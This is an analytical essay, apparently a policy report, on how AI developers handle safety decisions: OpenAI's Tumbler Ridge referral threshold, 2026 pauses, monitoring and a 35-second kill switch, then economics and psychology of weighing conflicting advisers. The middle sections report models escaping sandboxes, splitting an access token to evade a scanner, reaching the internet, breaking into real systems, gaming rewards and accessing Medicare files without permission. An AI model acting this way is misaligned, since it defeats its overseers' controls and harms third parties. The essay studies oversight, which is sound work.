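OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". These tests differ slightly, because a person can be dangerous without describing a plan, and it isn't clear which one the managers applied.

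The company also said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress needless police contact can cause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. That is a reasonable concern. Suppose reviewers find 5,000 equally violent accounts in a year, and five of those users go on to attack somebody. If the company reports all 5,000, then 4,995 of the referrals will be about people who would never have hurt anyone, and some of the resulting police visits may go badly.

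But the police had information that OpenAI lacked. Officers had visited the user's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms. Anyone who knew about both the visits and the chats would have had more reason to worry than either OpenAI or the police did. Because OpenAI required signs that an attack was imminent, it did not refer the chats to the police at the time. A referral might still not have prevented a shooting eight months later, especially since the police had already stepped in.

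The ban did little to reduce the danger the user posed, and it meant OpenAI could no longer monitor her through that account. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, relayed an allegation that ChatGPT had advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If some of those chats took place after June 2025, the ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. If they took place earlier, the reviewers may have had more evidence than OpenAI has suggested.

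The disagreement doesn't seem to have been between safety and product staff. The reported arguments against referral were about privacy and distress. However, a company that sells a chatbot also has a commercial interest in users believing their conversations are private.

After the shooting, Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa and said he was disappointed. By 26 February, OpenAI was saying that it had since changed its rules and would have sent the messages to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). A lower reporting threshold could also shift the decision to lower-level staff, since reviewers would no longer have to persuade managers that an attack was close.

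Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that AI companies should be more open about how they handle such cases, rather than make more referrals. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim about its new rules without seeing the chats. When British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that September, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the chat history. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons.

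### Pausing models inside the company

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended work on their own models after some of them had acted without permission.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | A long-running model got around its sandbox and a security scanner | Staff use of that model | Not stated | New tests and monitoring, and a replay of earlier failures |
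| OpenAI, disclosed in August | Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical threshold | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; for the largest run, smaller trials first |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Simulated attacks by AI agents, repairs, and a bar on internet access |
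| Anthropic, from July | Models broke into real computer systems during outside tests | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Brief for internal evaluations, several weeks for training, not stated for external evaluations | Automatic blocking of escapes, stronger isolation, and new practices for outside testers |

The first of these pauses involved a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when staff began to use it. They asked the model to work on a public benchmark and post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions told participants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted its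 results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method. Although the leak did little harm, it shows that even a quick intervention can come too late.

In another case, the model split an access token into two pieces so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. To test it, staff recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that seems to have been harmless partly by luck, because it would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out.

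The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who then has the final say on whether to continue. The user probably understands the task best and can recognise a false alarm, but also has the most to gain from carrying on.

One OpenAI employee saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" at the expense of its own speed. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post that includes the remark, thezvi found it worrying that such a decision counted as good news.

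The August pause consisted of many separate decisions. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to see which could safely resume. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said the company was "very far" from everything running normally again, according to Forkast. OpenAI later presented the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work "whenever we find" that the risk is unacceptable, wording that leaves open who has to make that finding.

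Before ending the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the live internet, and staff fixed these flaws. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Routes that are harder to exploit may therefore remain.

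The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. As far as outsiders can tell, then, OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

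No alert prompted Anthropic's halt. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest break-in happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. While the break-in went undetected, whoever had the authority to stop Anthropic's tests knew of no reason to do so. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

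Anthropic had caught other problems earlier and at less cost. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February staff discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April they froze all changes to the training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a warning. OpenAI's staff also underestimated a problem in July, when they restarted cyber tests after an outage without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

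That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its earlier work. This is better evidence of the company's priorities than a general promise, because Anthropic gave up new features that its customers would have noticed.

### Telling the people affected

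In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

By contrast, once OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it told the company within about a day. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had less to establish and little chance of keeping the matter quiet. Unless the Australian government had noticed the access itself, it couldn't investigate or protect its systems until OpenAI contacted it.

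Some delay is understandable, because a company has to find out what an agent did before it can give a useful account, and OpenAI was reviewing a great deal of past activity. The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But a company can send a short first warning and admit that the facts are uncertain. OpenAI investigates an incident before working out whether the law requires a report, which tends to delay the warning.

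The reasons for caution in the Tumbler Ridge case are also much weaker here. Warning a government about OpenAI's own agent would not have sent police to an innocent person's door. OpenAI mostly risked its own reputation and legal position, which are poor reasons for letting the affected party wait. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after learning of the access and before reporting it, but no evidence seems to have emerged that the launch affected the timing of the report.

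### Who can stop a run?

When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. A human responder began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today. This improved on an earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents, which, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, reviewed sessions only after they had ended, when it was too late to step in.

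The 30-minute rule that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack determines what that responder could do with the alert. When a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The people who want to continue therefore have to prove that the alarm is false, which is the opposite of how OpenAI treated its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

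The rule is less clear about disagreements. Researchers may be confident that an alarm is false, partly because they know the run well and partly because they want it to finish. If a security engineer still has doubts, the teams haven't settled the question conclusively, and on a literal reading they should pause the run. But OpenAI's description doesn't cover whether the engineer may stop the run alone, or whether a research manager may start it again.

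OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers little help to a responder with minutes to act. Under its fast-track procedure, OpenAI can ask the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to process a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. The group's chair should also coordinate with leadership on an immediate reaction. The procedure has no deadline, and Appendix B does not authorize a responder to stop a run while senior people confer. The procedure also applies only to the very large-scale harm that the framework covers. If a model got past a network restriction, the incident would probably not qualify until somebody recognized that it could lead to such harm.

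So the responder's authority seems to come from an operating rule, which OpenAI called its "current implementation". Managers could presumably weaken this rule without amending the framework, and therefore without asking the SAG for a recommendation.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for cutting off research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job receives an identification number, and the software running the model must confirm with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing more output. Once somebody orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses permission. Researchers also can't start a job involving agents without an approved safety case.

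A researcher or a monitoring system can order the stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must still decide to intervene, and that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the kill switch or how many of the stops were false alarms. When people make the decision, it can easily take longer than any other step. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm, about fifty times as long as the shutdown takes.

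Whether that is quick enough depends on the incident. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, so half an hour of discussion would still have left time to act. But the long-running model found a hole in its sandbox in only an hour, and a team that began its discussion when the model got out would have been too late to prevent the post.

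Anthropic has automated the decision to stop in some cases. When its new classifier detects that a model is trying to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human. Staff then decide whether to start again. This works well for a short test that is easy to repeat. It would be harder to accept for a large training run, where false alarms would be more disruptive and researchers would soon press for a less sensitive alarm.

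Customers also run OpenAI's models, and the company can't always stop those sessions automatically. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, the monitoring system blocks requests in some settings, but in others it can only send an alert while the conversation continues. The alert may go to an engineer at another company who knows little about why OpenAI considers the behaviour dangerous and whose own users are waiting for the service. A customer who hasn't set up alerts probably won't hear about the problem from this system.

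## What should a decision-maker infer when advisers with opposed interests disagree?

An engineer judging an alarm and a chief executive deciding on a launch both have little time and depend on advice they can't fully check. When one adviser recommends stopping and another recommends continuing, how far each recommendation should move the decision-maker depends on how often that adviser makes it when the system is harmful and how often when it is safe. A compromise halfway between the two is therefore rarely right. Those frequencies depend partly on what the adviser wants.

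### How much risk is too much?

Suppose again that the head of safety wants to delay the email assistant's launch by three weeks. Releasing it brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is harmful, and withholding it brings nothing. If p is the probability of harm, the expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only if p is below B/(B + L). With B = 1 and L = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so the chief executive should hold back the assistant even if he thinks it is 94% likely to be safe.

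Two advisers can agree about the probability of harm and still disagree about whether to launch. If both put p at 8% and the head of product thinks L is 9, his threshold is 10%, so he recommends release. More testing for leaks won't settle their disagreement, so it helps to ask each adviser for estimates of p, B and L as well as a recommendation.

The formula compares releasing with never releasing, but the choice is usually between releasing now and releasing later. Let B be a year's benefit, and suppose three weeks of work would be certain to find and fix any harmful fault. Waiting then gives up 3/52 of B, and the threshold for launching at once falls to 3/52 of 5%, or about 0.3%. If the work would find nothing, the threshold stays at 5%. Most real delays fall between these two cases.

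### How much a warning should count

Suppose 4% of comparable launches are harmful. Without advice, the chief executive would release the product. The head of safety warns him before 60% of harmful launches and 10% of safe ones. Trial users like 90% of safe products and 85% of harmful ones, because a short trial seldom reveals the harm. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, can be applied here by counting cases among 1,000 launches. The table also includes a second adviser, who warns before 70% of harmful launches and 60% of safe ones.

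| Evidence | Harmful launches | Safe launches | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| Selective adviser warns | 24 | 96 | 20% |
| Selective adviser warns, users like the product | 20.4 | 86.4 | 19% |
| Selective adviser doesn't warn | 16 | 864 | 1.8% |
| Frequent warner warns | 28 | 576 | 4.6% |
| Frequent warner doesn't warn | 12 | 384 | 3% |

The selective adviser's warning raises the risk to four times the threshold, and the good user test hardly lowers it. To bring the risk back below 5%, the head of product would need a result almost five times as common among safe systems as among harmful ones. Passing a repeat of the attacks would be enough if 90% of safe systems and no more than 18% of harmful ones would pass. He could also argue that the benefit is larger than assumed, since users' enthusiasm is better evidence about B than about p. But at a risk of 19%,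 B would have to be about four and a half times the original estimate to justify release.

The adviser who warns more often flags more of the harmful launches, but the chief executive should release the system even when she warns him, because the risk of harm after her warning is still only 4.6%. He would also release it if she said nothing, so her advice can't change his decision.

These percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, a company would need a record of its advisers' warnings and of what happened afterwards, including after launches that caused no trouble.

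### When advisers have a reason to exaggerate

An adviser who knows how the chief executive will react can adjust her warnings accordingly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk, because sending the message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it.

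In a simple version, the danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The chief executive wants restrictions that match the danger, and the head of safety wants them higher by a fixed amount b, her bias. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual restrictions and their ideal.

Suppose the adviser's bias, b, is 0.05 and the chief executive believes any number she gives him. When the danger is 0.40, she will report 0.45. If he learns to subtract 0.05, she will add more. Exact reports therefore can't remain credible, but she can still credibly report which of several intervals the danger falls in.

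The adviser must be indifferent between two neighboring messages at the boundary between their intervals, or she would have a reason to misreport nearby cases. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT teaching slides, derives the boundaries from this condition and shows that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals fill the scale when Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

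With b = 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so she can use at most three different messages. With b = 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two messages, which is still too high, so she can use only one. He learns nothing from it because she sends it in every case. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they repaired the proof and the theorem still holds.

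When b = 0.05, the three intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. "Little danger" is fairly precise, but "serious danger" covers more than half the scale. The three messages still make the chief executive's expected loss about four-fifths lower than it would be without advice. The head of product has the opposite bias, so he is vague when he calls a system safe and most precise when he admits it is dangerous.

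Advice that goes against an adviser's own inclination, such as a product manager's request for a delay, therefore deserves particular attention. *Good Lies*, a 2019 paper on misreporting by advisers, cites a similar result by Morgan and Stocken, that financial analysts whose preferences are uncertain can truthfully reveal only bad information. It also lists several studies in which analysts tended to bias their recommendations upwards.

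Cheap talk can also convey no information at all. If the chief executive ignores every safety report, staff have no reason to write informative ones, and he is then right to ignore them. This equilibrium always exists, even when both sides would prefer a more informative one.

These limits apply to claims the decision-maker can't check. A log of the email assistant's 6 failures in 300 attempts is easier to check, because someone else can repeat the attacks, than a tester's remark that a model feels slightly off. Advisers can still leave out evidence that can be checked. But *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises a result by Milgrom and Roberts that even a naive decision-maker is more likely to hear the relevant facts if the advisers have conflicting interests. One adviser often wants to report a fact that the other would rather conceal.

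### Does a second adviser help?

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) describes a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts, one after the other. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed, but consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction. Even experts with opposed biases don't reveal everything they know in this setting, though full revelation becomes possible in a longer debate where they can rebut each other.

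In this model, a decision-maker learns nothing more from a second product executive who wants to launch, or from a second safety researcher with the same leaning as the first. Real colleagues may still be worth consulting because they know different things. The result concerns only how candidly experts report what they already know.

For the email assistant, the head of product might reply that the 6 failures needed an attack no ordinary sender would think of. The head of safety might answer that instructions for it have been on a public forum since the spring. The exchange gives the chief executive a fact that neither adviser mentioned at first. OpenAI's written procedure has no stage for such an exchange, though one may take place informally.

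Rebuttal can also mislead. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi study a court in which each side gathers evidence and chooses what to disclose. A cross-examiner tries to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something relevant. Without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse. A confident executive could discredit a sound warning by suggesting that the testers left out the tests the model passed. Letting both sides see the full test logs would probably make that harder.

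More advisers aren't always better. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which advisers reveal less when the decision-maker has other advisers or better outside information, and the decision-maker can end up worse off. A tester might report a doubtful result less fully because she assumes the outside assessors will find it anyway.

Another theoretical solution is to punish disagreement. The decision-maker asks both advisers to report the facts and, if their reports differ, does something they both dislike, so neither gains by lying. Wolitzky notes that this isn't necessarily realistic. It would be hard to apply at an AI developer, because cancelling a launch would punish the head of product but might please the head of safety.

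### Why advocates may find more than a neutral investigator

A chief executive can't easily see how hard advisers look for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that, for this reason, two partisans may search better than one neutral investigator.

Applied to a launch, their model has a company choosing between full release, withholding the system, and a middle course such as a small trial. There may be a strong argument for release and a strong argument against it. The company follows the argument it learns of if it learns of only one, and takes the middle course if it learns of both or neither. It can't base its advisers' pay on their effort or evidence, which are too hard to verify, so it has to base their pay on the decision.

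Suppose each search has a 40% chance of finding something, and a neutral investigator gets a bonus whenever the company departs from the middle course. If she searches for arguments on one side only, she has a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching on both sides doubles her work but raises that chance only to 48%, because when she finds arguments on both sides they cancel out and the company stays on the middle course.

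An advocate gets a bonus only when her own side wins. Searching raises her chance of getting it from zero to 24%, so a large enough bonus can make the work worthwhile. To get the neutral investigator to search both sides, the company would have to pay her, on average, three times the amount that would compensate her for the effort. It could pay the two advocates just enough to compensate them for their effort. *Partisan Advocates*, a follow-up study, finds that partisans are also cheaper to hire than impartial agents. That is plausible for safety staff, since someone who joined a company because she fears a disaster doesn't need a large bonus to look for evidence of one.

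The argument holds only if the company rewards advisers on both sides. If it promotes product managers for growth but gives safety staff no credit for a justified delay, it effectively has an advocate only for the commercial side.

The timing of the searches also matters. Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time, an early finding by one can discourage the other, whose preferred decision is now out of reach. The company can keep her searching by also rewarding her when it chooses the middle course, but that costs more. If the advocates take turns, the company can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. Government budgets often work this way, with ministries making the case for spending before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Taking turns is cheaper, but it either slows the decision or leaves less time for each search. A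 safety team that has to wait for the finished product plan, and then gets nine days, loses most of that time.

How much a decision-maker should infer from an adviser's silence depends on how much time each side had to gather evidence. In Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, an arbitrator does better by hearing two opposed parties than by investigating alone, even if he is on average as well informed as they are. This is partly because he can put the burden of proof on the better-informed party. The burden should therefore fall more heavily on the people who want to launch a model when testers have had only a few days with it, since the testers are unlikely to be the better-informed side.

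### Formal and real authority

OpenAI's rules give the chief executive or a delegate the right to decide on a release. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls such a right formal authority and distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and often belongs to whoever has the information.

In one model, a boss and a subordinate both try to learn which of several projects is best. If the boss succeeds, she chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because she might choose something worse by herself. If she is informed about 10% of decisions and he about 80%, her choice goes ahead in 10% of decisions and his in 72%, although she could overrule him every time. In the remaining 18%, neither knows enough and no project goes ahead.

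When a boss has many subordinates, she has less time to study each proposal, so the subordinates have a larger share of the real authority. Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole show that the shorter a product's commercial life, the less the boss investigates before she approves it. A chief executive who must decide within days because a rival is about to launch may have little real authority over the release, even if nobody disputes his right to stop it.

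OpenAI's handling of the alert on 27 June 2026 illustrates this. The on-call staff had real authority over whether the test continued, because the leaders who could presumably have stopped it didn't know about the agents' message board. In the model, nothing happens when nobody is informed, whereas an AI test that is already running continues until someone stops it.

Subordinates may also withhold information from a boss. Suppose a product manager has early findings that would help the chief executive investigate a launch. If he shares them, she is more likely to form her own view and overrule him. In the example above, he would share them only if he expected her preferred choice to give him more than 80% of the benefit of his own. If their aims differ too much for that, giving him formal authority would lead him to share more, because she couldn't then use the findings to overrule him. For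 the same reason, some safety staff might be more open with a chief executive who couldn't reverse their decisions.

If some projects would be harmful and a subordinate can prove which ones, a boss who knows little can still use her formal authority by refusing to approve anything until he has ruled those out. Similarly, OpenAI doesn't let researchers start a job involving agents without an approved safety case. But the person who approves the safety case must be able to tell a proof from a confident assertion.

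### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Crawford and Sobel assume that the receiver knows the sender's bias. A chief executive may not know whether his head of safety is the selective adviser in the table or the frequent warner. If he thinks both equally likely, her warning raises his estimate of the risk from 4% to about 7%, and he should still wait. Release becomes the better choice only if he is roughly 90% sure that she is the frequent warner. Dismissing an adviser as an alarmist on a vague impression is therefore risky, at least when the prior risk is already close to the threshold. If only 1% of comparable launches were harmful, his estimate after her warning would stay below 2% with the same uncertainty about her, and he could release.

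Experience could reduce this uncertainty. *A Theory of Advocates* argues that a planner who consults the same advocate repeatedly learns how accurate the advice is, which gives the advocate less reason to distort it. A chief executive could soon notice that an adviser warns before most harmless launches. He would need much longer to learn how often she catches harmful ones, since these are rare. If he delays the launch each time she warns him, and her team then repairs the system, he may never find out whether the original version would have done harm.

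Even unbiased advisers may misreport because they care about their reputation, according to work by Morris cited in *Good Lies*. A safety researcher who doesn't want to seem alarmist, for example, might keep quiet about a moderate risk. A decision-maker would then have reason to give her warnings more weight and to be less reassured by her silence.

Advisers may also share blind spots. If two independent advisers, each as reliable as the selective one, both warn the chief executive, the estimated risk rises to 60%. If both rely on the same test, the second warning adds nothing and the estimate stays at 20%. The same applies to reassurance. In April 2025, several stages of review at OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update, but none of them tested for sycophancy.

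Park and Squintani (2024) analyse a related problem, a political leader's choice between two advisers. One has aims close to the leader's, but his information is either vague or partly known to the leader already. The other is more biased but is better informed or draws on separate sources. Neither is always the better choice. For an AI developer, a critical outside tester with her own methods could be more useful than a trusted colleague who has read the same reports as the chief executive, unless her bias is so large that her claims stop being informative.

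The decision-maker's own interests are probably the largest departure from the simple example, where L included everybody's losses. Suppose the company expects to bear only a fifth of the harm. Its loss is then 3.8 instead of 19, and its threshold rises from 5% to about 21%. A chief executive who follows the company's interest would release the system after the selective adviser's warning, even knowing that the risk was 20%.

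The decision-maker's interests also affect what he hears, because an adviser's bias in these models is the distance between her interests and his, even if hers are closer to the public's. A head of safety who fully counts harm to outsiders is therefore biased if he doesn't. The wider the gap between them, the fewer distinct messages she can credibly send. He could get more candid advice by appointing people who share his priorities, and OpenAI's leadership does appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group. But advisers who share his priorities would also tend to share his threshold, so they too would recommend release at a risk of 20%.

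## What do experiments show about how people use conflicting advice?

Psychologists have usually found that people stay too close to their initial opinion after receiving advice, though most of the experiments were small and used students. In the formal models, the decision-maker works out how often each adviser would make the same recommendation if the system were harmful and if it were safe, but few people can do that in their heads.

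### How far people move towards advice

In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant (the judge) estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers calculate the weight of advice as (final − initial) / (advice − initial). Suppose a chief executive puts the risk of a harmful launch at 3%, hears 8% from the head of safety and settles on 5%. He has moved two of the five percentage points between his estimate and hers, so the weight is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if he had ignored her and 1 if he had adopted her figure.

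*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. In its first study, 25 students estimated the dates of historical events and gave advice an average weight of 0.29, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022). One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the adviser's.

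Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39 across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The true figure may be lower. They found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature, and researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

The usual benchmark for the weight a judge puts on advice is 0.5, because averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates cancels some of the error. If each estimate has an error variance of 1, the average has a variance of 0.5. A judge who always moves 39% of the way toward the advice gets nearly all of that benefit, with a variance of 0.61² + 0.39², or about 0.52. But an average weight of 0.39 could also come from judges who adopt the advice completely in 39% of cases and ignore it in the rest. Their error variance would still be 1, so the advice would not make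 them more accurate.

A small shortfall can change a yes-or-no decision. With the 5% threshold from the earlier example, a chief executive who starts at 3% and moves 39% of the way to 8% ends at 4.95% and launches. If he had moved halfway, to 5.5%, he would have waited. The halfway benchmark also assumes that both people are equally well informed. If the head of safety has spent weeks with the model and her error variance is a third of his, he should give her estimate a weight of 0.75.

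The judges responded to an adviser's apparent quality. They moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested good advice, 37% towards those with neutral descriptions and 32% towards those who seemed poor. An adviser who seemed poor therefore had two-thirds as much influence as one who seemed good. Bailey and colleagues also conclude that judges responded to how accurate advisers seemed rather than how accurate they were. That conclusion is less certain, because they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of their combined analysis.

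Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people receiving advice formed an opinion of an adviser quickly and revised it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This could be a serious problem for a head of safety. Even the selective adviser in the earlier example, whose warnings were worth heeding, gave four false alarms for every correct warning, so a chief executive who launched despite each one might stop listening to her.

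The reasons an adviser gives matter too. In *Advisor gender and advice justification in advice taking*, Ribeiro, Hilal and Avila asked people to play a product manager and say how strongly they would recommend that the board launch a new electric boiler. Participants generally gave more weight to advice with an analytic justification than to advice based on intuition. The testers who doubted OpenAI's GPT-4o update were at a disadvantage because their advice was based on intuition.

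*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends people who discount advice. They would earn more in these experiments by trusting advisers more, but outside the laboratory, trusting people too much can be very harmful. A chief executive whose colleagues all want something from him has good reason to be guarded. But if he is equally guarded with everyone, he will also discount advice from the people who know most about the danger.

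### When several people advise the same judge

Most judges in these experiments had a single adviser. Fewer than 6% of the studies in the meta-analysis examined the effect of several pieces of advice, so there is less evidence about disagreement between advisers than about advice in general.

Yaniv (2012) reports that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight. If a person's own estimate and eight others are equally good and independent, the person should give the other eight a combined weight of 89%. If they give them 40% instead, each adviser gets only 5%. At an AI developer, separate warnings from specialists in biology, cybersecurity and model behaviour might therefore count for little more than one warning. That would be right if the specialists all relied on the same test, but a serious mistake if each had found a different fault.

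Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied how people combine advice from two sources. In their City Manager experiment, 69 participants on a university course forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. In each of 32 rounds, they made a first forecast, saw the advice and then made a final forecast. The game presented the advice as coming from a city decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert, but the researchers had written all of it beforehand.

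When participants saw advice from both AI sources, they gave a weight of about 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI and 0.28 to the personal AI in their final forecasts. So on average, people used advice from both sources rather than only the one they preferred. Participants never saw the human expert's advice alongside an AI source's, so we can't tell from this experiment which they would follow if the two disagreed.

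In some later rounds, the researchers made the two sources err in opposite directions by equal amounts. For example, if the correct answer was 400, the personal AI might say 460 and the enterprise AI 340. A participant who averaged the two would be right. One who started at 500 and used the weights above would end at about 430, and most of that error would come from the first guess.

The participants' average error was 24.9 in these rounds, compared with 30.3 in similar rounds where the enterprise advice had no such adjustment. The difference was too uncertain to show that the adjustment helped. Averaging the two recommendations would have reduced the error to zero, so the results do show how much accuracy people can lose by holding on to their first estimate.

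A head of safety might try something similar by overstating a danger because she expects the head of product to understate it. This would work only if she could predict his advice and the weight the chief executive would give each of them. If the chief executive read only her report, the exaggeration would mislead him. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that when an adviser doesn't know whether the decision-maker will consult the other source, no single recommendation can generally correct for that source in both cases.

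One possible remedy is to hear the advice before forming an opinion. *Decision-making for a social world* describes an experiment in which people used others' opinions to estimate the calories in foods. The researchers hid the food from some participants so that they couldn't make their own estimate first. These participants were more accurate than those who could see the food, because they weighed the opinions without favouring one of their own.

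The chief executive in the email example was already leaning towards a launch. He might do better to read the safety and product reports together before forming or stating a preference. But he would probably know about the waiting customer and the competitor long before he read either report. He also has useful knowledge of his own, and would lose more by setting it aside than most people lose by ignoring their guess about the calories in an orange.

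### AI systems as advisers

It isn't clear from the City Manager experiment whether people trust an AI system's advice more than a human expert's, because the estimates were imprecise and the ranking depended on how they were calculated. When participants had only one source, the weight they gave its advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the expert, using a method that gave more influence to rounds with large disagreements. Averaging the weights within each participant instead put the expert first, at 0.44, and the enterprise AI last, at 0.38.

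The experiment is better evidence of whether people seek advice at all. In ten rounds, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code before time ran out. They got it in about 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never got it, and three got it every time. Code length doesn't explain the whole drop, because some of it came from failed attempts and the forecasting tasks changed along with the codes.

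Even so, students playing a forecasting game passed up about half of their chances to see extra advice when they had to enter a four-character code to see it. This suggests that rules such as OpenAI's, which give directors the advice that leadership rejected only if they ask for it, may work poorly, though directors have much stronger reasons to ask than the students did.

An AI developer's leaders may also consult their company's own AI system about decisions that affect that system. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) raise the concern in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that AI systems could persuade people at AI developers to weaken safety standards. The eight researchers they surveyed disagreed widely about which situations were most dangerous. Even a system with no hidden aim could have too much influence, because executives might find its summaries more convenient than the full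 safety report.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Telling decision-makers about an adviser's bias, which seems a natural remedy, made matters worse in an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Students who could see jars of coins only briefly and from a distance estimated the coins' value, with advice from other students who could examine the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The estimators always earned money for accuracy.

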